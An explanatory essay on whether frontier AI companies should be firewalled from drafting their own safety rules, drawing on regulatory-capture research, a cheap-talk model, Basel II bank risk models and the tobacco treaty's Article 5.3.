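# Should frontier AI developers be firewalled from writing their own safety rules?

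## What a firewall would separate, and how AI companies take part in rule-making now

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have begun to write safety rules for these models, covering which dangers a company must test for, what it must disclose, and when a government may stop a release. A firewall bars people with a financial stake in an industry from some part of making or applying that industry's rules. Governments have imposed several kinds of firewall on tobacco companies and drug makers, but have given banks and aircraft makers a much larger role in theirs. There is no settled view on how large a role frontier developers should have.

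Suppose an official has to judge whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The people who know most about this trained the model, chose the tests and read the results, including any that the company never published. Most of them work for the company that will profit from selling the model. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those with expertise, and that the dominant technology companies that supply it "are not disinterested". The useful part of their advice is hard to separate from the self-serving part. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange had sent former senior officials with experience of fighting cybercrime. They gave Congress helpful information, mixed with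 points that suited the exchange.

### Conflict of interest, capture and the four tasks

A conflict of interest exists when someone's private interest could sway a judgement they owe to the public, even if they act in good faith. A lobbyist who argues at a hearing for a looser testing rule has a private interest but no conflict, because everyone there knows who pays her and nobody has asked her to be impartial. She would have a conflict if she sat on the committee that drafts the rule, because she would then owe the public an impartial judgement.

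Rule-making involves four tasks: supplying information, drafting the rule, deciding on it, and checking compliance. It matters which of these a company takes on. Companies routinely supply information in private meetings and written comments. They also draft rules. According to *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026), Anthropic was offering federal lawmakers its own safety bill in October 2026. Legislators and officials formally make the decision. As for checking, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing an industry standards body that would test models before deployment.

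Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public. Wei and colleagues require two conditions for capture, that a policy outcome goes against the public interest and that industry influence caused it. By this definition, a company that lobbies successfully for a good rule has not captured policy, and neither has an industry that had no influence over a bad one. Other writers use looser definitions. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) quotes several definitions, including one under which capture occurs when agencies consistently adopt the policies that regulated firms favour, whether or not those policies do any harm. Much of the disagreement over whether companies have already captured AI policy comes from people using different definitions.

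People also disagree about whether captured rules would be too strict or too weak. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms want strict regulation because licences and paperwork keep new rivals out. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies a version of this argument to AI. It calls the pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, one commercially and the other morally. Safety advocates are the Baptists, whose sincere worries can give cover to companies that want protection from competitors. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, likewise argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, which he defines as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. *Law Proofing the Future* reports that he considers AI especially prone to capture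 because innovation is fast, companies know more than regulators, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. Among people who study AI policy, the more common fear is that companies will get weak rules or none. A firewall on drafting is relevant to both concerns, since it would exclude developers whether or not they want a licensing scheme.

### Four strengths of firewall

Firewalls differ in how much they forbid. From the weakest to the strictest:

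1. Publishing contacts. Companies may take part in any task, but officials must record and publish whom they met and what the companies submitted.
2. Hearing interested experts without letting them draft or vote. Company scientists give evidence and answer questions, sometimes from a seat at the table. Other people write the text and decide on it.
3. Barring industry staff from rule-making bodies. Nobody who works for the industry may serve in the regulator or on its committees, whether by appointment or on loan. Companies can still send in evidence from outside.
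4. Limiting all contact to what regulation strictly needs. Officials collect data, inspect premises and enforce the rules, and otherwise keep their distance, as Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty has governments do with cigarette companies.

Publishing a register of officials' meetings does not limit companies' access, but it lets outsiders see who has access. Because such a register existed, a European interviewee in Wei and colleagues' study could report that 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission in 2023 were with industry. Most of the experts in the study doubted that transparency would be enough to curb companies' influence.

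Barring company staff altogether, instead of hearing them as experts, has a larger downside than it may seem. A company scientist who sits in the room without a vote can point out that a proposed test does not measure what the drafters think it measures. If she can only send a letter beforehand, she may never learn that they have misunderstood. But company staff who spend every coffee break with the drafters can also sway them without editing the text.

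A firewall also has to specify which of the four tasks it covers. A law could bar companies from any drafting and still let them test their own models and report the results.

### The channels companies use

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, when no government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a table of ways an industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

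Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and remedies officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, from private meetings to dinners, came up in 13. Ten interviews covered academic capture, in which company money and computing power shape what researchers study, and nine covered information management, in which companies withhold information from officials or select what to share. The status officials give technologists and chief executives came up in seven interviews, and influence over the media also came up in seven.

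Agenda-setting by AI companies took several forms. Companies told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China. They preferred to argue over engineering details, on which they had more data than anyone else. They also published their own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, and an executive at an American think tank thought that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. Yew and Judge (2025) similarly argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that the privacy tools, evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques that companies present as answers to public concerns also give them influence over the law.

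Barring company staff from committees and votes would not affect agenda-setting, research funding, or the deference that officials show to people who build models, all of which happen before anyone drafts a rule. Of the six channels of influence that came up most often, only advocacy would shrink much, and only under the strictest kind of firewall. Information management might get worse, because a company with no part in the process has less reason to volunteer what it knows. To address that problem, Wei and colleagues suggest reporting and monitoring requirements, which oblige a company to disclose information without giving it any say over the rule.

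Most interviewees feared that capture would produce rules that were too weak. They described diluted requirements, exemptions written for particular companies, duties shifted from developers to the businesses that deploy their models, and self-regulation in place of law. Some also expected lax enforcement. The possibility of companies using AI rules against their competitors came up in only three interviews. One expert discounted this concern because developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully, but they have since done so.

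Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured, but they would have had trouble agreeing on how to tell. Asked what AI regulation should achieve, they named 14 different goals, and only preventing harm came up in most interviews. Without some agreement on what the public interest is, nobody can show that a policy has gone against it. The study deliberately left out ways that industry influence helps the public, so it does not estimate what benefits a firewall would remove.

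Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in news coverage instead. They drew 25 articles at random from 100 that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum, and added 75 from Reuters. The Reuters articles appeared between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The initial search returned 24,629 results. The team cut these to 683 by keeping only Reuters articles with certain words in their titles, such as "openai", "musk" and "antitrust", then to 181 by judging the titles for relevance, and sampled the 75 from those.

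Two people coded each article against a list of 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement, market influence, elusion of law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. On the first pass, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they could not agree on. This left 249 instances of the mechanisms, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

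The most common cases were attempts to shape public debate, followed by elusion of law, in which companies disregarded or stretched antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16% of articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15%. The team also found ten cases of the revolving door, the movement of staff between governments and the companies they regulate. In four of these, an official held a stake in a company while in office.

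These numbers depend heavily on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters articles. Researchers picked the forum articles because they were about capture, while a wire service reports speeches and lawsuits more readily than private meetings, so neither figure measures how often companies lobby. The coders' low initial agreement is another reason for caution. One of the 27 mechanisms is a government adopting the industry's framing, and a coder who reads that a minister agrees with a company cannot easily tell whether the company persuaded her or she already agreed.

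Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure the extent or causes of capture, but they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. They endorse proposals from tobacco research for separating public from private interests and for binding rules on contact between governments and industry. Those proposals may be right, but the coding alone cannot support them, because it records what companies tried to do, not whether they succeeded. Much of what the team counted would also be unaffected by any firewall. For example, keeping a company off a drafting committee would not resolve its copyright disputes.

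### What companies put in writing

A US federal agency that proposes a rule generally has to publish it, invite comments from anyone and consider them before issuing the final version, which leaves a public record. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used these comments to test a concern known as information capture, in which well-funded companies gain control over decisions by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten agencies, and kept 2,664, mainly by discarding submissions shorter than two pages. A language model then extracted the sources that each comment cited.

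They found little sign of it. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so part of the industry's documented argument comes through trade associations. Businesses were not unusual in citing themselves. Just 38 commenters produced over half of all self-citations, and they included 13 civil society organisations and ten businesses.

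This is decent evidence that closing the comment process to companies would gain little, but weaker evidence about the official with the biological-weapons question. A citation count measures how much a commenter draws on existing sources, and the information a regulator most needs from a frontier developer is usually unpublished. Disclosing an alarming test result for the first time would not raise a company's citation count, but padding its letter with links would. In addition, the category's 709 comments come from businesses of every sort, only a handful of which are frontier developers.

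Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of the comments changed a rule, because many of the proposals have not led to regulation. The research they review on other fields is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love analysed 854 federal rules and found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in roughly two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter cautions that a rule matching one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture.

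To prove that companies made a rule worse, a researcher would need some idea of what officials would have written without them, and a reason to think that version would have been better. Interviews and news coverage seldom provide either, but they do document many attempts by companies to influence rules.

### The case for a firewall and the case against

Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, argued for exclusion in a short post on 2 October, writing that "you cannot trust tech billionaires to self-police and write the rules". He said that Mark Zuckerberg had drafted and circulated the voluntary AI pledge that President Trump was promoting, and that it contained no penalties and no timeline. He added that nobody lets airlines certify their own planes and grade each other, or lets nuclear operators or drug manufacturers do the same.

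The principle is clear, but the precedents are shakier than Khanna suggests. American aircraft makers do certify part of their own work, and American nuclear operators do inspect one another, but both do so alongside a public regulator. A policy executive at a European think tank, interviewed by Wei and colleagues, offered better support. The executive said that the stage before a proposal exists may matter most because it determines what the law looks like, and that powerful companies could be more involved at that stage than others.

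Anthropic's bill, for example, would let the government block a model only if the danger was both foreseeable and imminent, and only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to a Politico account that Merchant quotes. If Congress works from that text, anyone who wants a lower threshold will have to argue for changing it. Merchant calls the bill remarkably self-serving, though its language mirrors that of AI laws California has already passed.

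Opponents of exclusion suspect that groups outside the AI industry also have interests to protect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator for AI. It accepts that AI companies could capture such a body, even without corruption, but adds that schools and universities, health care, finance, lawyers, media companies and other white-collar professions whose income AI threatens also have something to protect. If that is right, a firewall against developers alone would leave the people drafting the rules open to influence from groups that want AI held back for their own reasons. Wei and colleagues add that some industry participation is "both inevitable and desirable", especially where it gives regulators technical expertise and a view of what companies are building.

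Sometimes an AI company wants tighter limits than the government does. Early in 2026 the US defence department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on safeguards against the use of its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Ramos, in *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*, takes the episode as proof that democracies need stronger public institutions so that nobody has to rely on a company's scruples. A sceptic about firewalls could take it as a warning about what a government might do if the industry had no part in writing the rules.

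Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also distrusts a regulator under White House control. He wants independent standard-setting and auditing, and points out that AI companies already have internal safety systems. If "independent" also means independent of the companies, his plan includes a firewall, because developers would supply the information while others wrote the standard and checked the results.

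## Banks' own risk models, and what is lost by trusting or excluding an interested expert

Gadinis's plan works only to the extent that the people writing the standard can believe what developers tell them. The classic economics paper *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows more than the person deciding and wants a somewhat different decision. In the model, the adviser is vague, in effect revealing only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Bank regulators later ran something like a large-scale test of this problem when they let big banks estimate the risks that determined their own capital requirements.

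### A worked example

Suppose a regulator has to choose how strict a safety rule should be, on a scale from 0 (the laxest rule that could be right) to 1 (the strictest). The right rule is equally likely to lie anywhere on that scale, and only the company knows where. The company wants a rule laxer than the right one by a fixed amount b, the divergence of interests, and the regulator knows b. The public's loss is the square of the gap between the chosen rule and the right one, so one large error is worse than several small ones that add up to the same size. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* uses the same squared loss and fixed bias.

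A regulator who ignores the company does best by choosing the midpoint, 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. More generally, if the regulator knows only that the right rule lies in a range of width w, choosing the midpoint gives an average loss of w²/12.

Suppose the company now gives advice, with b = 0.1. It cannot credibly report an exact number. If the regulator believed the number, the company would report a figure 0.1 too low. If the regulator added 0.1 to correct for this, the company would subtract 0.2, and so on until the number carried no information.

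A coarser message can still be credible. Suppose the company reports only whether the right rule lies below or above some cutoff c. The regulator then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is c/2 for "below" and (1 + c)/2 for "above". For honest reporting to suit the company, it must be indifferent between the two messages when the right rule is exactly c. The company then wants c − b, so c − b must be halfway between the regulator's two choices. Solving for c gives 1/2 + 2b, which is 0.7 when b = 0.1.

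The regulator therefore chooses either 0.35 or 0.85. The lower range is 0.7 wide and the upper range 0.3 wide, so the average loss is (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or about 0.031. Advice cannot reduce the loss further, because three credible messages would require b to be below 1/12. The company's message is more informative when it concedes that a strict rule is needed, because the regulator can then place the answer within a range of 0.3. When the company says that a laxer rule will do, the regulator learns only that the answer is below 0.7.

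Alternatively, the regulator could let the company decide. The company would always choose a rule 0.1 too lax, for a loss of 0.1², or 0.010. That is a third of the loss with advice, because a company that makes the decision itself has no reason to be vague about what it knows. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that handing the decision to a better-informed agent beats asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

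The regulator could also run its own tests. If these narrow the answer to a third of the range, the loss falls to (1/3)²/12 = 1/108, or about 0.009. This is slightly better than letting the company decide, and the regulator does not have to trust the company.

With b = 0.3, the formula gives a cutoff of 1.1, which is outside the range. The company would always prefer to say that a lax rule is enough, so the regulator learns nothing when it says so. Letting the company decide now produces a loss of 0.3², or 0.09, which is larger than the loss from ignoring the company.

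| Arrangement | Average loss, b = 0.1 | Average loss, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator ignores the company | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Company advises, regulator decides | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Company decides | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Regulator's own tests narrow the range to a third | 0.009 | 0.009 |

These results suggest three questions to ask about any industry that wants a part in making its own rules: how far its interests diverge from the public's, how little the regulator knows, and how much the regulator could find out for itself. The answers have to be weighed against each other. If the regulator already knows that the right rule lies within a range of width w, letting the company decide beats ignoring it only when b, the gap between the company's interests and the public's, is less than about 0.29w. The less the regulator knows, the wider that gap can be before deferring to the company does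 worse than ignoring it.

The model leaves out a good deal, including penalties for lying and any way to check claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places it at one end of a continuum. Models in which a company can withhold evidence but cannot lie are at the other end. When evidence can be checked, a regulator can assume the worst about whatever a company withholds, so companies with good results have a reason to show them. Cases with penalties for lying fall somewhere between these extremes.

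The model also has only one company, so no rival can contradict it. Even a go-between can help. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister hears a junior official's advice through a senior official with the opposite bias. For some degrees of disagreement, the minister does better with this filtered advice than by handing over the decision, contrary to Dessein's result.

Finally, the regulator in the model decides only once. A real regulator that defers to companies for ten years may lose the staff it needs to judge for itself. Its ignorance would then make deferring look like the right choice, even if its earlier deference had caused that ignorance.

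### How Basel II let banks measure their own risk

A bank's capital is the money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs its losses before anyone else has to pay. Deposit insurance and the prospect of government rescue encourage banks to take more risk, with less capital, than is good for the public. Regulators therefore set minimum capital requirements. The Basel Committee, a body of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees on international standards for them.

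The committee's first agreement, in 1988, sorted assets into a few broad categories with fixed capital charges. This gave banks an incentive to pick the riskier loans within each category, since these earned more and required no extra capital. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, was meant to fix this by letting banks use their own risk models if supervisors approved them.

The bank first estimates the probability that a borrower will default within the next year. A formula written by regulators then turns that probability into a risk weight, the share of the loan that counts when setting capital. The bank must hold capital equal to 8% of the weighted amount. For example, an estimated default probability of 0.38% gives a risk weight of about 65%, so an unsecured loan of €100 requires €5.19 of capital. At 0.54%, the weight is about 76% and the requirement is €6.09. Lowering a low estimate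 reduces the requirement more than lowering a high estimate by the same amount. Under an advanced version of the system, banks also estimate how much they would lose if the borrower defaulted.

Regulators wrote the formula, and banks supplied the numbers for it. Supervisors decided whether each model was good enough, and a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. Frontier developers that set their own danger thresholds have more freedom than the banks had.

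### What the banks reported

Supervisors could not examine all the models at once, so German banks moved their loan portfolios to their own models gradually. For several years, the same bank had some loans under approved models and others under the standard rules. It estimated default probabilities for both, but only the estimates from approved models affected how much capital it had to hold.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this to test whether banks estimated risk differently when capital depended on the estimates. They had central bank records on loans of at least €1.5 million from 1,603 banks, of which 45 used internal models. Their main test compared estimates of default risk for the same firm in the same year, where one bank's loan had moved to the new system and another's had not.

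Banks' estimates of default probability were 22% to 29% lower where they were used to set capital requirements. For the median borrower, correcting them would have raised the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. From 2008 to 2012, banks reported an average default probability of 1.8% for loans under internal models, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of those loans defaulted each year. The same banks' estimates for loans under the standard rules were about right or slightly too high.

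The gap was largest where understating risk saved the most capital. For the quarter of model-based loans that banks rated safest, the average reported probability of default was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. If the banks had used actual default rates in the formula, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of their model-based loans, an increase of 76%.

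Some of this could have been innocent. A bank whose model underestimates a firm's risk may offer it better terms than competitors do and win the loan, so the bank will accumulate borrowers whose risk it has underestimated. Consistent with this, Behn and colleagues found that the errors came mainly from loans made after the reform, and that banks did not lower their risk estimates on existing loans when a portfolio switched over. But lowering those estimates would also have been the easiest manipulation for supervisors to spot.

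The interest rates suggest that banks knew their loans were riskier than they reported. They charged an average of 8.8% on loans under internal models and 7.9% on loans under the standard rules, the reverse of what their risk estimates implied. A bank that won business because it mistakenly thought a borrower was safe should have charged less. The rates come from a much smaller sample, since the researchers had to infer them from firms' accounts, but the pattern also held for loans to the same firm in the same year. Banks with less capital also reported lower default probabilities for the same firm, as one would expect if they were trying to save capital.

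American data show a similar relationship. Several banks often share one large loan, and federal supervisors collect each bank's own estimate of the borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared these estimates for 14,870 loans and credit lines reported by 15 banks between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities. The difference between banks with little capital and banks with plenty could reach one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by 33%.

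The relationship remained when Plosser and Santos controlled for each bank's lasting characteristics, to test whether banks with less capital are simply more relaxed about risk. It was concentrated in loans to privately held companies, about which outsiders know less. When banks short of capital led a loan, their reported estimates explained less of the interest rate than those of better-capitalised banks did, which suggests that the banks short of capital left out information they had used to set prices. Some banks in the sample were still in a trial period, so their estimates did not yet determine their capital.

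Disagreement between banks is not enough to show bias. A Federal Reserve Board study of nine banks also found large differences in default estimates for shared loans, but only a few banks consistently departed from the median in one direction. Stronger evidence of bias is that banks' estimates fell when they had more to gain from low ones.

Banks' estimates of their trading risks are easier to check. A bank reports its value at risk, a loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. If losses exceed that figure much more often, the bank set it too low. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted these breaches in 497 quarterly observations of large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. With 63 trading days in a quarter, a bank with accurate estimates should average 0.63 breaches per quarter.

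The actual average of 0.54 seems acceptable, but the rate varied widely, from 0.09 breaches a quarter in 2002–2006 to 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. Banks were more cautious than they needed to be in calm years and far too optimistic in the financial crisis. Because the crisis surprised everyone, Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and allowed for lasting differences between them. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, over twice the overall average.

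The rules did penalize this. Regulators multiplied a bank's reported trading risk by 3 if it had four or fewer breaches in the past year, and by up to 4 if it had more, with the maximum applying at ten. A bank with four breaches had a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would bring extra scrutiny and a higher multiplier. Once over the line, it already faced much of that penalty and had less reason to avoid further breaches. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. This comparison is not conclusive, because bad trading days may cluster for innocent reasons, but the link with equity held when the researchers allowed for earlier breaches.

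A penalty that comes months later does little to deter a bank that is short of capital now. According to Plosser and Santos, American rules specified no penalty for credit models that performed poorly. The banking evidence also shows a weakness in the worked example, which treats the divergence of interests as fixed. Banks had more reason to understate risk when they were weak, and many were weak at once in 2008, when supervisors most needed accurate figures.

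### What banks' models were good for

The models still contained useful information. Behn and colleagues found that the models supervisors had approved were better at telling which borrowers would default than the models still awaiting approval. The banks' estimates were too low overall but ranked borrowers by risk more accurately. Going back to fixed weights would discard that ranking and restore the old incentive to make the riskiest loans in each category.

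*Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, makes much the same case for keeping internal models while limiting their effect. A uniform risk weight can mislead when banks have very different businesses. Banks also have a reason to build good systems for measuring risk if better measurement can lower their capital requirements, and the standard rules do not give them that reason.

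Having supervisors write the models might not help as much as expected. Behn and colleagues think that the bias would probably be smaller, but that banks would still change their behaviour once the rules were in place, for example by lending more to borrowers whose risk the official model underestimated. They also leave open whether the reform was harmful on balance, because they do not weigh the danger from thinner capital against the benefits of more lending. Banks with internal models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks.

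Closer supervision did have some effect. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank reviewed internal models in its largest supervisory project. Arnal and Lannoo report that the review produced over 5,000 findings and added about €275 billion to banks' risk-weighted assets, an increase of roughly 12% for the models under review. But it came years after supervisors had begun approving such models. In Germany, supervisors had difficulty partly because they examined models one at a time and could not see the interest rates on individual loans, so they lacked some of the evidence that later exposed the banks.

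### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to keep internal models but limit how far they could lower capital requirements. Under this limit, called the output floor, a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once using its own models where they are approved and once using only the regulators' standard method. It must use its own total or 72.5% of the standard total, whichever is higher.

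In the committee's example, a bank has risk-weighted assets of 76 by its own calculation and 140 by the standard one. The floor is 72.5% of 140, so the bank must use 101.5. At a capital requirement of 8%, it needs 8.12 of capital instead of 6.08. It still benefits from using its own models, because the standard method alone would require 11.2.

A floor also helps in the worked example. When b = 0.3, letting the company decide was worse than ignoring it. Suppose the company can instead choose any rule no laxer than 0.3. If the right rule is above 0.6, the company chooses one 0.3 too lax, for a loss of 0.09. If the right rule is below 0.6, the company chooses 0.3, the middle of that range, for an average loss of 0.6²/12, or 0.03. The overall average loss is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.054, compared with 0.083 for ignoring the company. To set this floor, the regulator needs to know how biased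 the company is but not what the right rule is.

The case for a common limit in banking came partly from tests in which banks rated the same assets. In a 2013 Basel Committee exercise, 32 large banks rated identical hypothetical loans, and their ratings differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios by as much as two percentage points from a benchmark of 10%. For 22 of them, the ratio moved by no more than one point. A later study found average risk weights on home loans ranging from 5% to 80%, though some of that spread reflected real differences between the loans.

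The European Union is phasing in the floor, from 50% of the standard figure in 2025 to 55% in 2026 and 72.5% from 2030. At 55%, the floor for the bank in the example would be 77, barely above its own figure of 76, so the rule has had little chance to constrain banks yet. Concessions for certain company loans and mortgages run until the end of 2032, and the EU could extend them to 2036.

Banks want to loosen the output floor before it takes full effect. When the European Commission asked for views on the competitiveness of European banking in 2026, the European Banking Federation called for longer concessions and, less emphatically, a lower percentage. Walker (2026), in *Rewriting the output floor*, found that of the options under discussion, making the temporary relief permanent would give banks the biggest cut by 2033. The Commission plans a banking reform by early 2027, according to Euronews'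 *EU plans banking reform by early 2027 to unlock billions in investment* (2026).

Some of the pressure to change the output floor comes from the French bank regulator. Wilkes (2026), in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*, reported in October that it wants permanent changes and that its Finnish and Dutch counterparts are resisting. By December, Alexander (2026), in *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*, reported that a senior French official was arguing that the European Central Bank's review and other repairs to the models had already dealt with unjustified differences between banks. Arnal and Lannoo disagree, saying that material differences remained after the review. A firewall that kept bank employees out of the decision would not settle this dispute, because regulators are on both sides of it.

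Britain published its final rules in January 2026 and will apply most of them from 1 January 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026). It is following the same path to the full floor but starting later. Banks there can keep their existing models for trading risk until 2028, which leaves time to see what the United States does.

In March 2026, American regulators proposed capital rules without a general floor. *US blows the floors off Basel III* presents this as a reversal, since the United States had fought to include floors in the international agreement. Arnal and Lannoo consider that comparison misleading, because the proposal would also stop the largest American banks from using internal models to set capital for credit risk, leaving a floor with little to limit. The banks would keep their models for trading risk, but in some cases could use the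 standard figure when it was lower, making it a ceiling on what the models required. Begley and colleagues found that banks short of capital had understated their losses in this same area.

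## Tobacco: a treaty that keeps the industry out of policy

Bank regulators kept using banks' own risk estimates after learning that the estimates were biased, and set a floor to limit the damage. Governments have been stricter with cigarette companies. In 2003 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry. Ralston, Bialous and Collin (2022) point out in *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?* that no other convention of this kind is explicitly meant to manage the risks from one named industry.

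### Why governments wanted the industry out

In 1977 and 1978 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and R.J. Reynolds, set up the International Committee on Smoking Issues. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. The companies nevertheless agreed to maintain that there was a "controversy" and that only more research could establish whether smoking caused disease, according to *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, which quotes their internal papers. They also agreed to resist warning labels implying that smoking caused disease and to "hold the line" on what they would admit to their own governments, so an official who doubted one company's account and asked another would have heard the same thing.

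In 2001, while governments were negotiating the treaty, the companies announced international marketing standards that they had written for themselves. WHO urged governments to reject voluntary codes, and Myers (2001), the president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, dismissed the standards as a sham "aimed at heading off real restrictions".

Earlier that year the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, had passed a resolution on the tobacco industry. It cited an expert committee's finding that tobacco companies had deliberately tried for years to undermine the anti-smoking work of governments and WHO. The case for a firewall therefore rested on the companies' record of deception as well as their financial interest.

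### Article 5.3 and its guidelines

Under Article 5.3, which is one sentence long, governments that set or carry out public health policies on tobacco "shall act to protect these policies from commercial and other vested interests" of the industry, in accordance with national law. In November 2008 the treaty's governing body adopted guidelines on how to do this, with four principles, eight recommendations and 34 sub-recommendations.

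The first principle in the text published by WHO (2011) is that the industry's interests are in "fundamental and irreconcilable" conflict with public health. The second and third require governments to be open about their dealings with the industry, and the industry to be open with governments. The fourth is that governments should not give tobacco companies incentives to set up or run their businesses, because their products are lethal.

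Most of the recommendations relevant to a firewall concern contact, drafting and staff. Officials should meet the industry only when strictly necessary to regulate it, and in public where possible. They should refuse partnerships, non-binding agreements, and any voluntary code that companies offer as a substitute for enforceable law, such as the 2001 marketing standards. They should also turn down draft bills from companies and offers to help write them.

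Under the guidelines, nobody who works for the tobacco industry, or for an organisation that furthers its interests, should sit on a government body or advisory group that sets or implements tobacco policy, or on a national delegation to treaty meetings. Officials should give up any direct interests in the industry and take no gifts or payments from it. The guidelines recommend only disclosure for people who move between the industry and government. Applicants for relevant public posts should declare past work for tobacco companies, and officials who plan to join one within a set period after leaving should tell their institution.

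Governments should still require tobacco companies to report regularly on production, market share, marketing spending, revenue, lobbying and political donations, and should penalise false or misleading answers. Other articles of the treaty require manufacturers to disclose the contents of cigarettes and their smoke to the authorities. The industry therefore keeps only the first of the four tasks of rule-making, supplying information, and is compelled to perform it.

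This arrangement serves the regulator better than the one in the worked example, where the company could slant its advice without penalty. It also weakens the objection that a firewall deprives regulators of what companies know. But officials get answers only to the questions they thought to put on the reporting form, and the guidelines let companies withhold legally protected trade secrets from the public.

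### How far governments apply it

The guidelines only "encourage" governments to follow them, and most have followed few. *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) measured this by checking reports that 155 of the treaty's 179 parties had filed by early 2015, along with laws, codes of conduct and World Bank data, against 24 of the 34 sub-recommendations. It left out the other ten, including those on state-owned tobacco companies, because they were vague, overlapped with others or had little to do with political influence. A country scored one point for each sub-recommendation it had acted on, even partially.

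On average, countries had acted on 16% of the sub-recommendations. Of the 128 countries with at least one relevant measure, 106 had acted on fewer than eight sub-recommendations, and only eight had acted on more than half. Most of the measures were general rules on gifts, conflicts of interest or political donations that had nothing to do with the treaty. The true figure may be higher, because officials in only 15 countries answered the researchers' emails and unwritten practices are hard to find in documents. It may also be lower, because the researchers gave full credit for partial action.

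Countries that acted on the treaty usually restricted only their health ministries. Latvia barred the industry from its committee on smoking in 2010, while someone with links to Philip Morris reportedly worked on tax policy in the finance ministry. Norway's finance ministry used the industry's figures on smuggling to help set tobacco taxes, despite doubts about their accuracy. Only two countries' formal rules against industry-drafted policy explicitly covered ministries other than health. Fooks and colleagues warn that partial exclusion may not reduce influence at all, because companies turn to whichever offices will still meet them. In Britain in 2000, tobacco companies seem to have weakened health policy through the prime minister's office when other departments would not deal with them.

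More governments have acted since then. By 2025, 102 countries had reported at least one measure in line with the guidelines, according to *Implementing the World Health Organization - Framework Convention on Tobacco Control Article 5.3*, a study of 17 Indian states.

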